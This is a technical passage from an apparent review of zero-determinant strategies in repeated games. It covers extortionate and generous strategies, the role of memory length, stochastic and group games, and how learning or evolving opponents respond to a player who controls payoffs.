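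An extortionate player X can make her gain at most 3 times Y's in this game, where gains are measured from −1, the payoff when both play hawk. In the prisoner's dilemma, she can make this factor, χ, as large as she likes. She reaches χ = 3 here by playing hawk in every round. If Y plays dove, she gains 3 and he gains 1, and if he plays hawk, neither gains anything. She can't enforce a larger χ because she has no harsher move than hawk.

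### A donation that is too large

In additive games, g is the sum of one part that X's move determines and one that Y's move determines. X can enforce the relationship if her part can go low enough to offset the highest value of Y's part and high enough to offset the lowest. The minimum δ is the range of Y's part divided by the range of hers. To fix Y's payoff in the ordinary donation game, X needs a δ of at least c/b, as before, because Y's part varies by c and hers by b.

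Now suppose that players can donate a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 at a cost of 2.5, or nothing. Mutual small donations earn each player 2, more than the 1.5 from mutual large donations. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, report that X cannot enforce the generous line on which she falls short of 2 by twice as much as Y. The parts of g show why:

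| Donation | X's part of g | Y's part of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Small | −7 | 5 |
| Large | −10.5 | 9 |

g also includes a constant of 2, so Y can raise it to 11 by donating the large amount, while X can lower it by only 10.5 and cannot fully offset the points Y wastes. If both make large donations, each gets half a point less than 2, but the line requires X to lose twice as much as Y.

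X can enforce the same slope if she lowers the baseline from 2 to 1.5. In an endless game, she can answer a large donation with a large one, a small donation with a small one 13 times in 14, and no donation with a small one 3 times in 14. Y then averages 1.5 a round if he always makes large donations, 1.79 if he always makes small ones and 0.64 if he never donates, so he still does best to donate the small amount.

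McAvoy and colleagues targeted a payoff line that X cannot enforce, using a program that adjusts X's strategy to reduce its distance from that line. Y's choices could still produce payoffs across an area rather than only along a line, but his best reply was to make small donations.

### Equal shares and proportionate shares

Players may also differ in how much they can give. In an example by Dimou and McAvoy, X can give up 1 so that Y gains 3, while Y can give up 1 so that X gains 2. If both always cooperate, X gets 1 and Y gets 2. Equal payoffs then differ from proportionate payoffs, in which Y always gets twice as much as X, as under mutual cooperation.

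X's cooperation lowers her payoff relative to Y's by 4 points, and Y's cooperation raises it by 3. She can therefore enforce equal payoffs if δ is at least 3/4, which means at least four expected rounds. At exactly 3/4, she does this by defecting first and then copying Y's last move. If Y always cooperates, both average 1.25 points. In an endless game, she would return three out of four of his donations.

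For proportionate payoffs, g is twice X's payoff minus Y's. X's cooperation and Y's cooperation each change g by 5 points, in opposite directions, so X can enforce proportionate payoffs only if the game never ends. Tit-for-tat enforces this relationship, so it no longer equalises payoffs once the players differ.

Only X, who has more to give, can enforce equal payoffs. Y cannot, because if X always cooperates, he gets 2 and she gets 1 even if he returns every donation, and he has no way to give more.

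### Groups

Hilbe, Wu, Traulsen and Nowak extended zero-determinant strategies to groups in 2014. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015), Pan, Hao and colleagues studied a game in which each player may put tokens into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor above 1 and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. They found that one player can fix the total payoff of all the others if the group or the factor is small.

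The test shows how the control shrinks if we treat the others as a single opponent, since they may coordinate. Suppose that each player has one token per round and the factor is 1.5, so each player gets 0.5 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. These are the average payoffs that X can set for the others:

| Players | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
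| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 or more | None | None |

In a group of ten, X's token adds 1.35 points to the others' total. If the nine others all contribute, they raise their own total by 3.15 points, more than X can offset. With N players and a factor r, X keeps some control over that total only if r is at most N/(N − 2).

She can also extort less in a larger group. In the two-player version she can demand any ratio of gains, but in a group of ten she can claim at most 3.86 times the others' average payoff, because if the nine others all contribute and she never does, they earn 0.35 each and she earns 1.35.

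X can make her payoff equal the others' average in a group of any size, provided the game never ends. To do this, she contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who contributed in the last round. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so payoffs differ only by what players put in.

Dimou and McAvoy note that the test also applies to a coalition whose members can coordinate their moves. With a factor of 1.5, two of the ten players are enough to set the average payoff of the other eight anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3. In a large group, the coalition needs about a sixth of the members.

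### When copying is unbeatable

Tit-for-tat equalises payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by copying the opponent's last move. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* reviews when this works in other symmetric two-player games. In these games, tit-for-tat is unbeatable, in the sense defined earlier, exactly when it equalises payoffs. It does so only if each move can be given a score such that the difference between the players' payoffs in a round is always the difference between their moves' scores.

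Rock-paper-scissors has no such scores. If Y plays rock, paper, scissors and repeats, X copies his rock just as he plays paper, so she loses every round after the first. Copying only after a loss does no better. That rule is unbeatable if and only if a game has no cycles of this kind, and in the prisoner's dilemma it amounts to grim. X can still equalise payoffs in rock-paper-scissors by choosing at random, so a relationship can be enforceable even when copying doesn't enforce it.

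*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* studies what happens when X copies someone who isn't her opponent. In its example, Alice and Bob work for the same firm. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce and Bob decides how much orange juice. Each faces a different competitor, but their markets are otherwise identical. Alice copies Bob and wants to earn at least as much as he does.

Copying Bob's moves guarantees Alice the same payoff as his only if each move earns the same whatever the competitor does. Otherwise, they could make the same move forever while her competitor responds in a way that lowers her payoff and his competitor does not. She can equalise their payoffs under a weaker condition. There must be a best move and a worst move whose payoffs do not depend on the competitor, and all other payoffs must lie between these two. She can then match Bob's payoff by switching between the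 two moves, because this lets her set her own payoff anywhere in that range.

In one example, a move earns 1 or −1 depending on which competitor uses it. In a simulation, Alice started with this move and copied Bob only when he did better. Bob used the same move, so copying changed nothing, and she kept earning −1 while he earned 1. A strategy that equalises payoffs raised her payoff to 1. The paper also proves that occasional exploration can make copying unbeatable in some games where plain copying is not.

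### Limits instead of lines

The quantity g doesn't have to be a combination of the two payoffs. Dimou and McAvoy start from the generous line in the prisoner's dilemma on which X's payoff falls short of 3 by twice as much as Y's. They define g as X's shortfall minus twice Y's, then multiply its negative values by 1.2. This doesn't change any signs, so g is still at least zero when X cooperates and at most zero when X defects. If X makes the altered g average zero, the original g averages zero or more. X's shortfall is then at least twice Y's, so the possible payoffs fill an area on one side of the line. A factor of 0.8 gives an area on the other side. In both cases, a selfish Y still does best by cooperating.

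Sometimes X can enforce only a limit on payoffs. In Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, each player has a private inclination to cooperate or defect and loses some payoff by acting against it. X cannot see Y's inclination, so she cannot compensate for its effect on Y's payoff, and Liu and colleagues prove that she cannot enforce any exact linear relationship between their payoffs. If the penalty for cooperating against one's inclination differs enough from the penalty for defecting against it, she can still enforce some inequalities, such as keeping Y's payoff below a certain level.

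### Games that change from round to round

So far the payoffs have been the same in every round. In a stochastic game they depend on a state, which can change by chance or because of what the players do. X may then be unable to correct a deviation in the next round, because her move might have no effect in the new state. McAvoy and colleagues showed that X enforces a relationship if she can assign a number ψ to each combination of a state and one of her moves so that, in every round,

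$$g(s,x,y) = \psi(s,x) - \delta\,E[\psi(s',x')] - (1-\delta)\,E[\psi(s_0,x_0)]$$

Here s is the state, s′ and x′ are the next state and X's next move, and $s_0$ and $x_0$ are the opening state and X's opening move. Summing the rounds with their usual weights cancels the ψ terms, as in the identity for memory-one strategies. The condition is sufficient, but McAvoy and colleagues do not show that it is necessary.

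In one game, blue and red coins appear in alternate rounds. X is the blue player and Y the red one. Whoever takes a coin gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Both always reach for their own colour and choose only whether to reach for the other's. If both reach for a coin, one of them gets it at random.

When the coin is blue, only Y has a real choice. X scores 1 point more than Y if he leaves it and, on average, 1 point less if he reaches for it. When the coin is red, the roles are reversed. X can therefore equalise payoffs in an endless game by reaching for a red coin exactly when Y reached for the last blue one.

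McAvoy and colleagues had a program search for a strategy for X that would make both players' payoffs equal in this game with an expected length of 100 rounds. The program played X against 100 random opponents in turn, adjusting X's strategy after each round. By the end, the two players' payoffs would be almost equal whatever strategy the opponent used.

The correction can also come many rounds later. In another of their games, a round of the prisoner's dilemma is followed by many rounds in which nobody can gain or lose anything. X remembers only the last round, but she can use her own moves to record what Y did. In the first empty round she copies his move from the prisoner's dilemma. She then repeats her own last move up to and including the next prisoner's dilemma, so there she plays what he played in the previous one. This works even if she can't see his moves in the empty rounds.

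## Whether a longer memory lets the controller enforce more

The two-move test holds for strategies of every memory length, but it doesn't determine how much memory X needs to enforce a relationship that passes it. Dimou and McAvoy proved that one round is enough if X remembers the probabilities she used in that round, rather than the move they produced. If a strategy of any memory length makes a quantity g average zero at some δ, then such a one-round rule does the same at the same δ.

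McAvoy and Nowak call such a rule a reactive learning strategy. Suppose X decided to cooperate with probability 0.8, her random draw came out as defection, and Y cooperated. A memory-one player reacts to the outcome DC. A reactive learning player reacts to the 0.8 and to Y's cooperation, so her next probability of cooperating would be the same if her draw had come out as cooperation.

### From any strategy to a simple one

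The proof starts by dropping X's own moves from her memory. When X uses a strategy that enforces the relationship and Y plays a fixed sequence of moves, X makes each move in each round with some overall probability, averaged over her earlier random draws. A new strategy that uses these probabilities directly depends only on Y's past moves, and g has the same expected value in every round.

A real Y may react to X's moves, but this doesn't help him if she ignores her own past moves, because her past draws then contain no information about her next one. Reacting can help him if her moves depend on her earlier ones. In an example by Dimou and McAvoy, g is 1 if the players' moves match and −1 if they don't, and X tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever. g averages zero against any fixed sequence, but a Y who waits to see her first move can match it in every later round.

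The next step compresses Y's history into one number, which we can call the debt. It is the total of g that the remaining rounds still have to bring in, with the usual weights counted from now. It starts at zero, and a round that brings in g changes it from W to

$$W' = \frac{W-g}{\delta}$$

The division by δ is there because the next round may not take place.

Finally, let M and m be the largest and smallest debts that can arise under the original strategy. At each of these two debts, that strategy prescribes a move, possibly a random one, that keeps the next debt between m and M whatever Y does. At any debt W from m to M, the new strategy has X use the move for M with probability p = (W − m)/(M − m) and the move for m otherwise. The next debt is then the same mixture of two numbers between m and M, so it also stays in this range. Since later rounds carry less and less weight, the contribution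 of a bounded debt shrinks to zero, and g averages zero.

X doesn't need a separate record of the debt, because she can work it out from the probability p she used last and update it using Y's last move. If Y has n moves, the whole strategy consists of 2n + 1 numbers, one for the opening and one for her reply to each of his moves from each of the two building blocks. Dimou and McAvoy proved the same result for endless games, and showed that if X can enforce a relationship in one game, she can also enforce it in every longer one.

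### When remembering the outcome is enough

The three-to-one split of gains at its minimum δ of 9/13 is an example. The debt ranges from −13 to 0, and X cooperates for certain at −13 and defects for certain at 0. She starts at 0, so she defects. If Y cooperates, g is 7 and the debt becomes −7 × 13/9, about −10.1. That is 7/9 of the way to −13, so she cooperates with probability 7/9. The other replies follow in the same way, giving (1, 0, 7/9, 0), the same strategy found algebraically for short games.

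This is an ordinary memory-one strategy because both building blocks are pure moves. After cooperating, X can act as if the debt had been −13, and after defecting, as if it had been 0. On average this gives the same debt as remembering the probability. If a building block is itself a random mixture, her move doesn't reveal which block she was using, so she has to remember the probabilities.

The earlier example in which mixing shortens the required game is a case of this. X has two moves, up and down, and Y has left and right:

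| g | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays up** | 4 | 1 |
| **X plays down** | −1 | 0 |

At δ = 2/3, X can make g average zero with the building blocks "play down" and "toss a coin between up and down". She starts with down, switches blocks each time Y plays left, and keeps the same block when he plays right. If he always plays left, for instance, g averages −1 in one round and 1.5 in the next. Discounting reduces the 1.5 to 1, which cancels the −1.

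When X's coin flip gives down, her move looks the same as the one she makes in the other mode. To work out her mode from Y's moves alone, she would have to know whether he has played left an odd or an even number of times since the game began. So "one round of memory" is a little misleading here, because the probability she remembers is a summary of everything Y has done.

With pure moves as building blocks, δ must be at least 3/4. Dimou and McAvoy make this comparison only for building blocks, so it doesn't by itself rule out some other memory-one strategy that works when δ is below 3/4.

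Dimou and McAvoy show that pure moves achieve the lowest possible δ if the same move by Y raises g whatever X does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this condition holds for the equalisers and every line with a slope of at least −1.5 or at most −4. Remembering more rounds does not let X enforce any extortionate or generous line at a lower δ, so the minimum of 9/13 for a slope of 3 holds for any memory length.

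For slopes between −4 and −1.5, mixtures work at slightly lower discount factors than pure building blocks. For example, pure building blocks enforce the line $s_X + 2s_Y = 7.5$, with baseline 2.5 and slope −2, from δ = 1/3, while mixtures enforce it from δ = 3/11. At δ = 3/11, X cooperates with probability 5/8 in the first round. After that, she repeats her last probability if Y cooperated and switches between 5/8 and 17/24 if he defected. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3.75 and Y gets 1.875. If he always defects, X gets 0.36 and Y gets 3.57. Both pairs lie on the line.

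No memory-one strategy can enforce this line below δ = 1/3, because Ichinose and Masuda proved that zero-determinant and unconditional strategies are the only memory-one strategies that enforce lines in games that may end, and neither kind enforces this one. So X can enforce more with a longer memory. But in this example the longer memory helps only in games with 1.4 to 1.5 expected rounds, and a selfish Y always defects on this line.

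### Additive games need even less

In additive games, X doesn't need to remember her own probabilities either. Dimou and McAvoy proved that anything X can enforce in these games with some strategy, she can also enforce with a reactive one, again at the same δ.

The reactive strategy can be built from the original one. If Y repeats one move forever, the frequencies with which X plays each of her moves after the first round, computed with the usual weights, become her reply to that move. She keeps her original opening. This works because Y's part of g doesn't depend on X's move, so X can offset it in the next round without knowing what she played in this one.

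For example, suppose that cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and that X wants to earn twice as much as Y. Y's cooperation raises g by 5 and X's lowers it by 7, so δ must be at least 5/7. In the game that ends when a die shows six, X can defect in the first round, then cooperate with probability 6/7 after Y cooperates and always defect after Y defects. If Y always cooperates, X averages 2.29 and Y averages 1.14.

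### Keeping payoffs on one side of a line

The universality theorem applies to any quantity X can compute from a single round, including the altered g that confines payoffs to one side of the generous line with slope 2. The original g for this line is 0 after CC, 7 after CD, −8 after DC and −2 after DD. If X multiplies the two negative values by a factor ℓ and makes the result average zero, the original g averages

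$$(\ell-1)\,(8v_{DC}+2v_{DD})$$

where v stands for the long-run frequencies. Whether ℓ is above or below 1 therefore decides on which side of the line the payoffs fall.

Dimou and McAvoy simulated the case δ = 0.95, a game of 20 expected rounds, with factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Their formulas give these limits:

| Factor ℓ | X's shortfall as a multiple of Y's | X's and Y's payoffs if Y always defects |
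|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Between 0.63 and 1.74 | 0.81, 1.74 |
| 1 | Exactly 2 | 0.78, 1.89 |
| 1.2 | Between 2.30 and 8.22 | 0.74, 2.02 |

For the last row, X can open with cooperation and then play roughly (1, 0.23, 1, 0.21). Both building blocks are pure, so a memory-one strategy is enough.

A selfish Y still cooperates in all three cases, but the factor cannot rise indefinitely. Y's own shortfall works out as

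$$\Big(3-\tfrac{16\ell}{7}\Big)v_{DC}+\Big(2-\tfrac{4\ell}{7}\Big)v_{DD}$$

When ℓ is greater than 21/16 (about 1.31), the first bracket is negative, and he can get more than 3 by defecting once and then cooperating until X forgives him.

X can push the payoffs to one side of a line in this way, but she generally can't make them follow a curve. Dimou and McAvoy note that a relationship such as $s_X = s_Y^2$ is not enforceable in general.

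### Controlling how successive rounds relate

The theorem doesn't cover quantities that depend on two rounds at once. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2021) shows that a player who remembers two rounds can control some of these. Her strategy has 16 probabilities of cooperating, one for each pair of successive outcomes. If we subtract 1 from the probabilities for pairs in which she cooperated in the more recent round, the 16 resulting numbers average zero against any opponent when weighted by how often each pair occurs. The reason is the same as for the memory-one identity. If she makes these numbers proportional to products of payoffs from the two rounds, she enforces a relationship between those products.

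In Ueda's first example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each of the 16 numbers is −1/20 times Y's last payoff minus 1, times X's payoff in the round before. This enforces

$$\text{average of }\ (\text{Y's payoff now}-1)\times(\text{X's payoff one round earlier}) = 0$$

If each round is weighted by X's payoff in the round before, Y's average payoff is exactly 1. Against a Y who always cooperates, X does very well, with an unweighted average of 4.25 to Y's 1.13.

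But the strategy doesn't guarantee X more than 0 a round. If she cooperates and Y defects in two successive rounds, she cooperates again with certainty and keeps cooperating for as long as he defects, so he gets 5 a round and she gets 0. The relationship still holds, because all the weights are zero. X also can't swap the roles and tie her own payoff to Y's earlier one, because some of the 16 probabilities would have to be above 1 or below 0.

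Ueda also built an extended version of tit-for-tat. X cooperates after CC and defects after DD. After a round in which only one player cooperated, her reply depends on the round before:

| Round before last | After CD | After DC |
|---|---|---|
| CC or DD | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |
| CD | Defect | Cooperate |
| DC | Cooperate | Defect |

Tit-for-tat makes X's average lead over Y zero. The extended version makes five times her average lead equal to the average product of her leads in successive rounds. She comes out ahead if the same player tends to lead in successive rounds, and behind if the lead tends to alternate between the players.

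Ueda expected this strategy to cope well with errors because it resembles a memory-two strategy by Yi and colleagues that does. But when errors are rare, it does worse against a copy of itself than tit-for-tat does. After a slip during mutual cooperation, both players toss coins, and working through the cases shows that they end up in mutual cooperation half the time and in mutual defection the other half. A slip during mutual defection also leads to each outcome half the time. Two copies therefore average 2 a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

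The construction extends to any number of rounds, n, by using products of payoffs from n successive rounds. A longer memory also lets X enforce ordinary lines with the zero-determinant strategies that Glynatsi and colleagues define, which react to payoffs from several rounds ago. This works because, in an endless game, a player's average payoff is the same whichever round in memory one uses to calculate it. For example, a player who copies Y's move from two rounds ago gives both players the same average payoff, just as tit-for-tat does.

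### More ways to keep cooperation stable

Whether players need a longer memory to reach an equilibrium is a separate question. Two players repeating the pattern CC, CC, DD have to remember more than the last outcome, because CC must lead to CC the first time and to DD the second. But players often don't need such patterns. Dimou and McAvoy cite *Repeated games with one-memory*, a 2009 paper by the economists Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, among the results showing that a short memory is enough for optimal payoffs in some kinds of game.

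Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which strategies sustain full cooperation if X reacts to Y's last n moves. In the endlessly repeated donation game with n = 2, X must always cooperate after Y cooperates twice. If Y cooperated once and defected once, X's chance of cooperating, averaged over the two orders, can be at most 1 − c/(2b). After Y defects twice, it can be at most 1 − c/b.

The middle condition comes from a Y who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over two rounds he loses c once and receives b an expected $p_{CD}+p_{DC}$ times, where the subscripts are now his last two moves, the older one first. His total payoff, $b(p_{CD}+p_{DC}) - c$, must not exceed the 2(b − c) he would get from steady cooperation. With c = 1 and b = 3, the average of the two probabilities can be at most 5/6. The earlier X, who cooperated with probability 0.85 after one defection in two rounds, was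 just over this limit, so an alternating opponent could earn more against her than by always cooperating.

For three rounds there are five ways of deviating to check: always defecting, and repeating CD, CCD, CDD or CCDD. The conditions multiply with longer memories, but they become simple again if X only counts how many of Y's last n moves were defections. After k defections she can cooperate with probability at most

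$$1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{b}$$

and these limits hold against opponents with any memory. With a cost of 5 dollars, a benefit of 15 and n = 3, she can cooperate eight times out of nine after one defection, seven out of nine after two and six out of nine after three.

A longer memory doesn't make the controller's punishment lighter overall. If Y defects once, she has to lower her probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) in each of the next n rounds. He then loses at least c in total, as much as he saved by defecting, but the loss is spread over n rounds instead of one. For errors at a fixed rate, Glynatsi and colleagues could confirm only equalisers as cooperative equilibria. For n = 1 the only one they confirmed is generous tit-for-tat, and longer memories add variants that punish with a delay. Whether other strategies also qualify is an open question.

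More memory may still make cooperation easier to reach. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players in the donation game with a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 1. Everyone defected at first. Newcomers arrived one at a time with random probabilities of cooperating. Each either took over the population or died out, and those that earned more were more likely to take over. Each simulation introduced 10 million newcomers when players remembered one or two rounds, and 20 million when they remembered three. Cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common, and it increased with memory length. The increase was much smaller when players could react only to the number of defections, although that is enough to sustain cooperation in this game once it is established.

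The strategies that lasted longest also punished recent defections more than older ones, which the equilibrium conditions don't require. This happens because a random newcomer almost never cooperates with probability exactly 1 after full cooperation, and among strategies that come close, those that punish immediately resist invaders better.

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied groups whose members contribute to a common pool. They found that as memories lengthen, a randomly drawn cooperative strategy becomes more likely to resist every possible invader, relative to a randomly drawn strategy that leads to mutual defection. This happens because a long memory helps a player punish rare defectors in a cooperative population, whereas punishing rare cooperators among defectors changes little, since everyone there defects anyway. Longer memories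 therefore raise the relative number of cooperative strategies that resist all invaders, without making individual strategies better.

They also let memory length evolve in a population of 10 players who all started with one round of memory. When players met in pairs, memory grew, cooperators replaced defectors and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. Longer memory could spread because populations drift from strategies that resist every invader, however long its memory, to similar ones that are vulnerable, and long-memory newcomers are better at invading these. When all 10 players took part in the same game, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

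## How learners, populations and people respond to a controlling strategy

When X enforces a line with a positive slope, Y does better by cooperating, but X benefits only if Y acts on that incentive. Ueda remarks that zero-determinant strategies bring about cooperation through the opponent's learning rather than through rationality. In his view, they change the old question of how cooperation emerges into one of how to control other agents.

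### A learner who improves step by step

Suppose Y knows nothing about X. He makes small changes to his four probabilities and keeps any change that raises his payoff. Press and Dyson asked whether such a learner would leave the starting point that is worst for X, where Y always defects.

Against an extortionate X, always defecting leads to permanent mutual defection. Suppose Y then cooperates once and goes back to defecting. He gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. X cooperates in the next round with probability φ(χ + 4), and each time he exploits her she cooperates again with probability 1 − φ(4χ + 1). He can therefore expect (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) rounds in which he gets 5 points instead of 1, and his overall gain is

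$$4\cdot\frac{\chi+4}{4\chi+1} - 1 = \frac{15}{4\chi+1}$$

This is 1.15 points at a slope of 3 and 0.71 at a slope of 5. It is positive for every slope, so the learner starts to cooperate. For general payoffs, the same calculation gives the formula that Press and Dyson found for the gradient of Y's payoff:

$$\frac{(T-S)(S+T-2P)}{(P-S)+\chi(T-P)}$$

It has the same sign as S + T − 2P, the amount by which the pair's total payoff changes when only one player cooperates instead of both defecting. Under the linear payoff relation X enforces, Y receives a fixed share of any change in the total, so his payoff falls when the total falls.

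Press and Dyson then simulated ten learners against an extortionate X with a slope of 5. The learners differed in how easily they could change each of their probabilities. All ten ended up cooperating fully, as did every learner in a much larger group. The final scores for the ten were 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. This evidence was numerical, and Press and Dyson said they had no proof.

As Mirani and McAvoy describe it, Chen and Zinger (2014) considered any path along which Y's payoff keeps rising until no small change can raise it further. If S + T lies between 2P and 2R, every such path ends at the highest payoff Y can get, which he gets by cooperating. The result holds for every zero-determinant strategy with a positive slope, including generous and extortionate ones.

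Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the proof to games that may end. They showed that raising any of Y's four probabilities of cooperating in response to the last round never lowers his payoff, whatever his current strategy. Raising his probability of cooperating in the first round sometimes lowers his payoff, but raises it once the other four probabilities are as high as they can go.

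### Learners who get stuck

A learner can get stuck at always defecting when S + T is less than 2P. Take payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 2.8 and S = 0, and an extortionate X with a slope of 2. If Y always cooperates, he gets 2.93 and X gets 3.05. If he always defects, both get 2.8. But each isolated attempt to cooperate lowers his total payoff by 0.42 points, because S + T is 5 and 2P is 5.6. A learner who starts from always defecting and accepts only small changes that raise his payoff therefore stays there.

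Mirani and McAvoy found that learners often stop short of the best reply when S + T is below 2P or above 2R. If X's strategy is not zero-determinant, this can also happen in the standard range. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) gives an example, the strategy (1, 2/3, 0, 1/4) in the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Against this strategy, a learner limited to reactive strategies earns 1.29 a round by always defecting. The learner could earn 2 by always answering cooperation with cooperation, but every small step in that direction from always defecting lowers the payoff. Mirani and McAvoy report that some noise, either in the learning or in the moves, helps learners get unstuck.

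### An opponent who refuses

A Y who understands what X is doing can also defect in every round. If her slope is 3, he loses 0.91 points a round by doing this and she loses 2.73. This makes sense for him only if he expects her to give in and lower the slope.

Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. They say that a Y who can imagine X changing her strategy has a "theory of mind" about her, and that X should watch such a Y for signs of refusal. If she sees them, she might reduce her slope, perhaps to 1. Against a Y who only climbs towards higher payoffs, she can leave her strategy in place and stop paying attention. If she has stopped paying attention, refusal is futile even for a Y with a theory of mind, because she won't notice it.

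Y can also commit himself first. Suppose he plays the generous strategy (1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) and never changes it, while X looks for the slope that earns her most. Her payoffs are then very different from those against someone who always cooperates:

| X's slope | X's payoff if Y always cooperates | X's payoff if Y plays the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 |
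| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

Her payoff falls as she demands more, so her best choice is a slope of 1, which is fair. Chen and Fu call strategies with this effect unbending, and show that in the donation game every zero-determinant strategy with a slope above 1 and a baseline above P is unbending.

They also list win-stay lose-shift, but it gives an extortioner a reason to demand less only if S + T is below 2P. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet that condition, and an extortioner earns more against win-stay lose-shift at a slope of 5 (2.47 a round) than at a slope of 3 (2.36).

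### Extortioners among themselves

Extortioners earn less as they become more common, because they get only 1 point a round from each other. Suppose everyone in a population either always cooperates or extorts with a slope of 3. An extortioner gets 3.73 from a cooperator and 1 from another extortioner, while a cooperator gets 3 from a cooperator and 1.91 from an extortioner. Extortioners spread while they are rare, but once they make up more than 4/9 of the population, they earn less than the cooperators and their share shrinks. At 4/9, everyone averages 2.52, less than the 3 they would get without extortioners. If a few tit-for-tat players join this population, they get 1 from each extortioner, as extortioners do, but 3 from the cooperators and from each other.

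*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) makes the same point about equalisers. Its example is the strategy (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent at 2 points. The equaliser earns 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, so it wins each direct contest. But it earns only 2 against a copy of itself, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each. Win-stay lose-shift players therefore do better on average in any mixture of the two strategies. In simulations with 1,024 players, each meeting eight random opponents, the equaliser died out whether it began with 40% or 60% of the population.

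Adami and Hintze also started populations made up only of the equaliser and let its probabilities mutate at random. In 40 runs of about 500 generations each, the populations evolved towards a forgiving, mostly cooperative strategy, roughly (0.94, 0.23, 0.27, 0.42). Without mutation, the equaliser narrowly beats this strategy, because the equaliser earns 2.125 against it while the strategy earns 2.11 against itself. With mutation, the equaliser loses this advantage because its mutated copies are usually no longer zero-determinant.

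Zero-determinant players who could recognise one another would avoid these problems. Players who cooperate with one another and use the equaliser only on everyone else can take over a population that always defects, provided they start as more than 20% of it. Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, since other players can evolve to imitate the recognition signal or to counter it.

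### How generosity spreads

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, followed populations in which every player enforces some line. If all players use the same baseline κ and slope χ, each earns κ. If one newcomer raises the baseline by a small amount ε, solving the two line equations gives the newcomer κ + ε/(1 + χ) and the resident in that game κ + χε/(1 + χ).

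The resident gains more, but only in its game with the newcomer. In a population of N players, that is one game out of N − 1. The newcomer therefore comes out ahead if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\chi} > \frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\chi\varepsilon}{1+\chi}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \chi < N-1$$

In a large population with a positive slope, the baseline gradually rises until it reaches R and everyone is generous. If the slope is negative, as it is when everyone always defects, the baseline falls. In a population of 10, an extortionate strategy can resist generous newcomers only if its slope is above 9. In a population of two, extortion always wins because the only other member is the victim.

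Extortioners still contribute to this process. In a population that always defects, an extortioner earns 1 like everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Once it has spread, the slope is positive and more cooperative newcomers have an advantage. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded all strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never became cooperative. Their earlier study of the donation game also found that extortioners are never the most common type but act as a catalyst for cooperation.

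Generous populations can also decline. Unconditional cooperators score as well among generous players as the generous players do, so they can spread by chance, and defectors then exploit them. In the simulations, small populations spent most of their time near mutual defection, and large ones near full cooperation.

The argument about baselines considers only newcomers who resemble the residents. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which strategies withstand every possible newcomer when payoffs have only a weak effect on who is imitated. In a large population, a newcomer then takes over more often than chance would allow if

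$$s_{NN} + 2s_{NR} > s_{RN} + 2s_{RR}$$

where, as before, N stands for newcomer and R for resident, so that $s_{NR}$ is a newcomer's payoff against a resident. The most dangerous newcomers cooperate fully with their own kind but hold back against the residents. Suppose such a newcomer falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by d against a generous resident with slope χ. The resident then falls short by χd. On the left, the newcomer loses 2d compared with full cooperation, and on the right the resident loses χd, so the newcomer succeeds if χ is above 2. Residents must therefore not be too generous. For a population of N players the exact limit is (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1.97 for 100 players.

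Stewart and Plotkin proved that generous strategies within this limit can also replace any zero-determinant strategy with a lower baseline. They then simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players in the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. When players could use only zero-determinant strategies, the populations all began with extortion and on average evolved to generosity. When players could use any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than they would have by chance.

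These results assume that anyone can meet anyone. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) looks at players who mostly meet their neighbours. It mixes unconditional cooperators and extortioners with a memory-one strategy that a search algorithm had optimised and that turned out to be unbending. The share of unbending players stayed almost constant however much the extortioners demanded, and cooperation was much more resilient when unbending players were present.

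### Evolution towards the highest payoff

In the work on generosity, large populations do better than small ones. Nowak found the same in a wider set of games, without restricting players to strategies that enforce a line. He simulated the prisoner's dilemma; the snowdrift game, where it is best to do the opposite of the other player; the stag hunt, where it is best to do the same; and the harmony game, where cooperating is always best.

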